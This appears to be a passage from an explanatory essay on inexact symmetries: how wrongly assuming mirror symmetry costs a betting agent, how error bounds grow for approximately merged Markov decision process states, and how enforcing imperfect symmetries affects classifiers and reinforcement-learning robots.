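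How nearly mirror symmetry holds therefore depends on what we are studying. The weak interaction makes only a minute difference to a reflected patient who takes a reflected medicine, but it makes aligned cobalt-60 emit more than twice as much in one direction as in the other. A bound that covers all histories must be loose enough to include the cobalt.

An agent can do worse by assuming mirror symmetry even if its utility function is correct. Suppose it cares only about money, and two identical detectors sit directly above and directly below some cobalt-60. The nuclear spins point upwards and are as well aligned as in the experiment. The agent can bet on which detector will register the next electron. If it assumes mirror symmetry, it gives each detector a 50% probability, so it turns down a bet that costs 0.60 and pays 1 if the lower detector registers first. The actual probability is 70%,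 so the bet's expected payout is 0.70.

### Errors over many decisions

Computer scientists have studied how errors in both utilities and probabilities add up when an agent makes a series of choices. They often model the situation as a Markov decision process, in which each action gives a reward and leads to a new state with some probability. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so that a reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in Lorentz boosts.)

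Ravindran and Barto, in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, examined what happens if an agent merges states and actions that are only roughly equivalent. In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, so that moving east from one square corresponds to moving north from another. If the first move succeeds with a probability of 0.9 and the second with 0.8, a simplified model could use 0.85 for both. They proved that an agent that follows the best plan for the simplified model loses at most

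(2/(1 − γ)) × (Kᵣ + (γ/(1 − γ)) × δ × Kₚ/2).

Kᵣ is the largest error in a reward, Kₚ/2 is the largest error in the probability of ending up in any group of merged states, and δ is the range of rewards in the simplified model. Suppose both errors are 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1:

| γ | Bound on the loss | Highest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 100 |

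For an agent that cares about the distant future, the bound guarantees nothing, because it exceeds everything the agent could lose. The factor 1/(1 − γ) plays much the same role as the number of steps n in the earlier bound. An error of 0.01 at every step adds up to 0.01 × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.999. Ravindran and Barto point out that the loss can be unlimited without discounting. But the loss is zero if the errors don't change which option comes first, because the agent still chooses correctly.

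Later work bounds the differences between particular states. Taylor, Precup and Panagaden (2008) defined a distance between states that is zero exactly when a perfect simplification could merge them, and proved that their optimal values differ by at most this distance. *Equivariant Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Vehicle-to-Infrastructure Systems* (Bou Chaaya and Bennis, 2026) considers roadside antennas that direct signals at passing cars. If roads were perfectly symmetric, rotating the cars' positions by 90 degrees would rotate the best choice of signals too, but real roads are not. If a rotation changes rewards by at most ε_R and expectations about the next state by at most ε_T, the optimal values of the original and rotated states differ by at most (ε_R + γε_T)/(1 − γ).

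### What happens when a learning system has to respect an inexact symmetry?

Engineers build symmetries into machine-learning systems so that the systems need fewer examples. A network that gives the same answer for an image and its mirror image, for instance, doesn't have to learn about each separately. But it also can't respond to any difference between them.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) calculates the lowest possible error for a classifier that respects a group. Such a classifier has to give everything on an orbit the same label, so it does best by choosing the most common one. If it has to give an image the same label when the image is turned upside down, it can't tell 6 from 9. These make up a fifth of the digits, and it has to get half of them wrong, so its error is at least 10%. In a test with printed digits,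 such a network was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 96.6% for an unconstrained one. It slightly exceeded the theoretical limit of 90% accuracy, probably because an upside-down 9 differs from a 6 in some fonts.

If the aim is to minimise the average squared error of numerical predictions, the best constant to use on an orbit is the mean of the true values. The average squared error that remains is their variance. The midpoint used earlier minimises the largest error instead. If three equally likely histories have utilities of 0, 0 and 0.9, the largest error is 0.6 with the mean of 0.3 and 0.45 with the midpoint of 0.45.

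Imposing a symmetry on a network can hurt its performance even if the symmetry never contradicts the data. Wang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. The two sides of its workspace were different shades of grey, so the mirror image of a real scene never occurred. A network built with reflection symmetry could in principle have used the shades to tell left from right, but it succeeded only 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an unconstrained network.

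Newer experiments concern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, placed obstacles on a grid that otherwise looked the same after a quarter-turn. An obstacle breaks the symmetry only for moves that run into it. But the system estimates the value of each square from the values of the squares it can reach next, so an error near an obstacle spreads across the grid. As the number of obstacles grew, a system that treated the quarter-turn symmetry as exact got worse much faster than the others.

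The results on simulated robots depended on how badly the symmetry failed. Strictly symmetric systems had some of the best final results on a swimming task where the symmetry was nearly exact. But they became unstable or failed altogether on a task in which a robot arm had to reach a given position and orientation. Chang and colleagues got better results on that task with a system that learns where the symmetry fails and ignores it there. The system compares two predictions of what will happen next, one that assumes the symmetry and one that doesn't, and treats a large disagreement as a sign of failure. The method helps little when something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere, because the system then ignores the symmetry almost everywhere.

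Other recent work encourages symmetry without enforcing it. *Structuring Value Representations via Geometric Coherence in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes a method that learns near-symmetries and keeps estimated values nearly constant along their orbits. *EquiBim* (2026) reports that even mild encouragement made two-armed robots worse at several tasks, such as handing a block from one arm to the other, although it improved their performance overall. This was apparently because it suppressed useful differences between the arms.

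Choosing the right symmetry also matters. In *MIRROR* (2026), robots learned four tasks by imitation. Using symmetries the method discovered in the data raised the average success rate from 80.5% to 85.1%, but hand-designed symmetries gave a lower average than using none.

In all these experiments, symmetry helps by letting a system apply what it learns in one situation to others. This is a reason to use an inexact symmetry when learning someone's preferences from a few examples. The reason doesn't apply if the agent already knows the utility function. Quotienting by an inexact symmetry can then simplify the agent's calculations, but only by discarding differences that the agent cares about.
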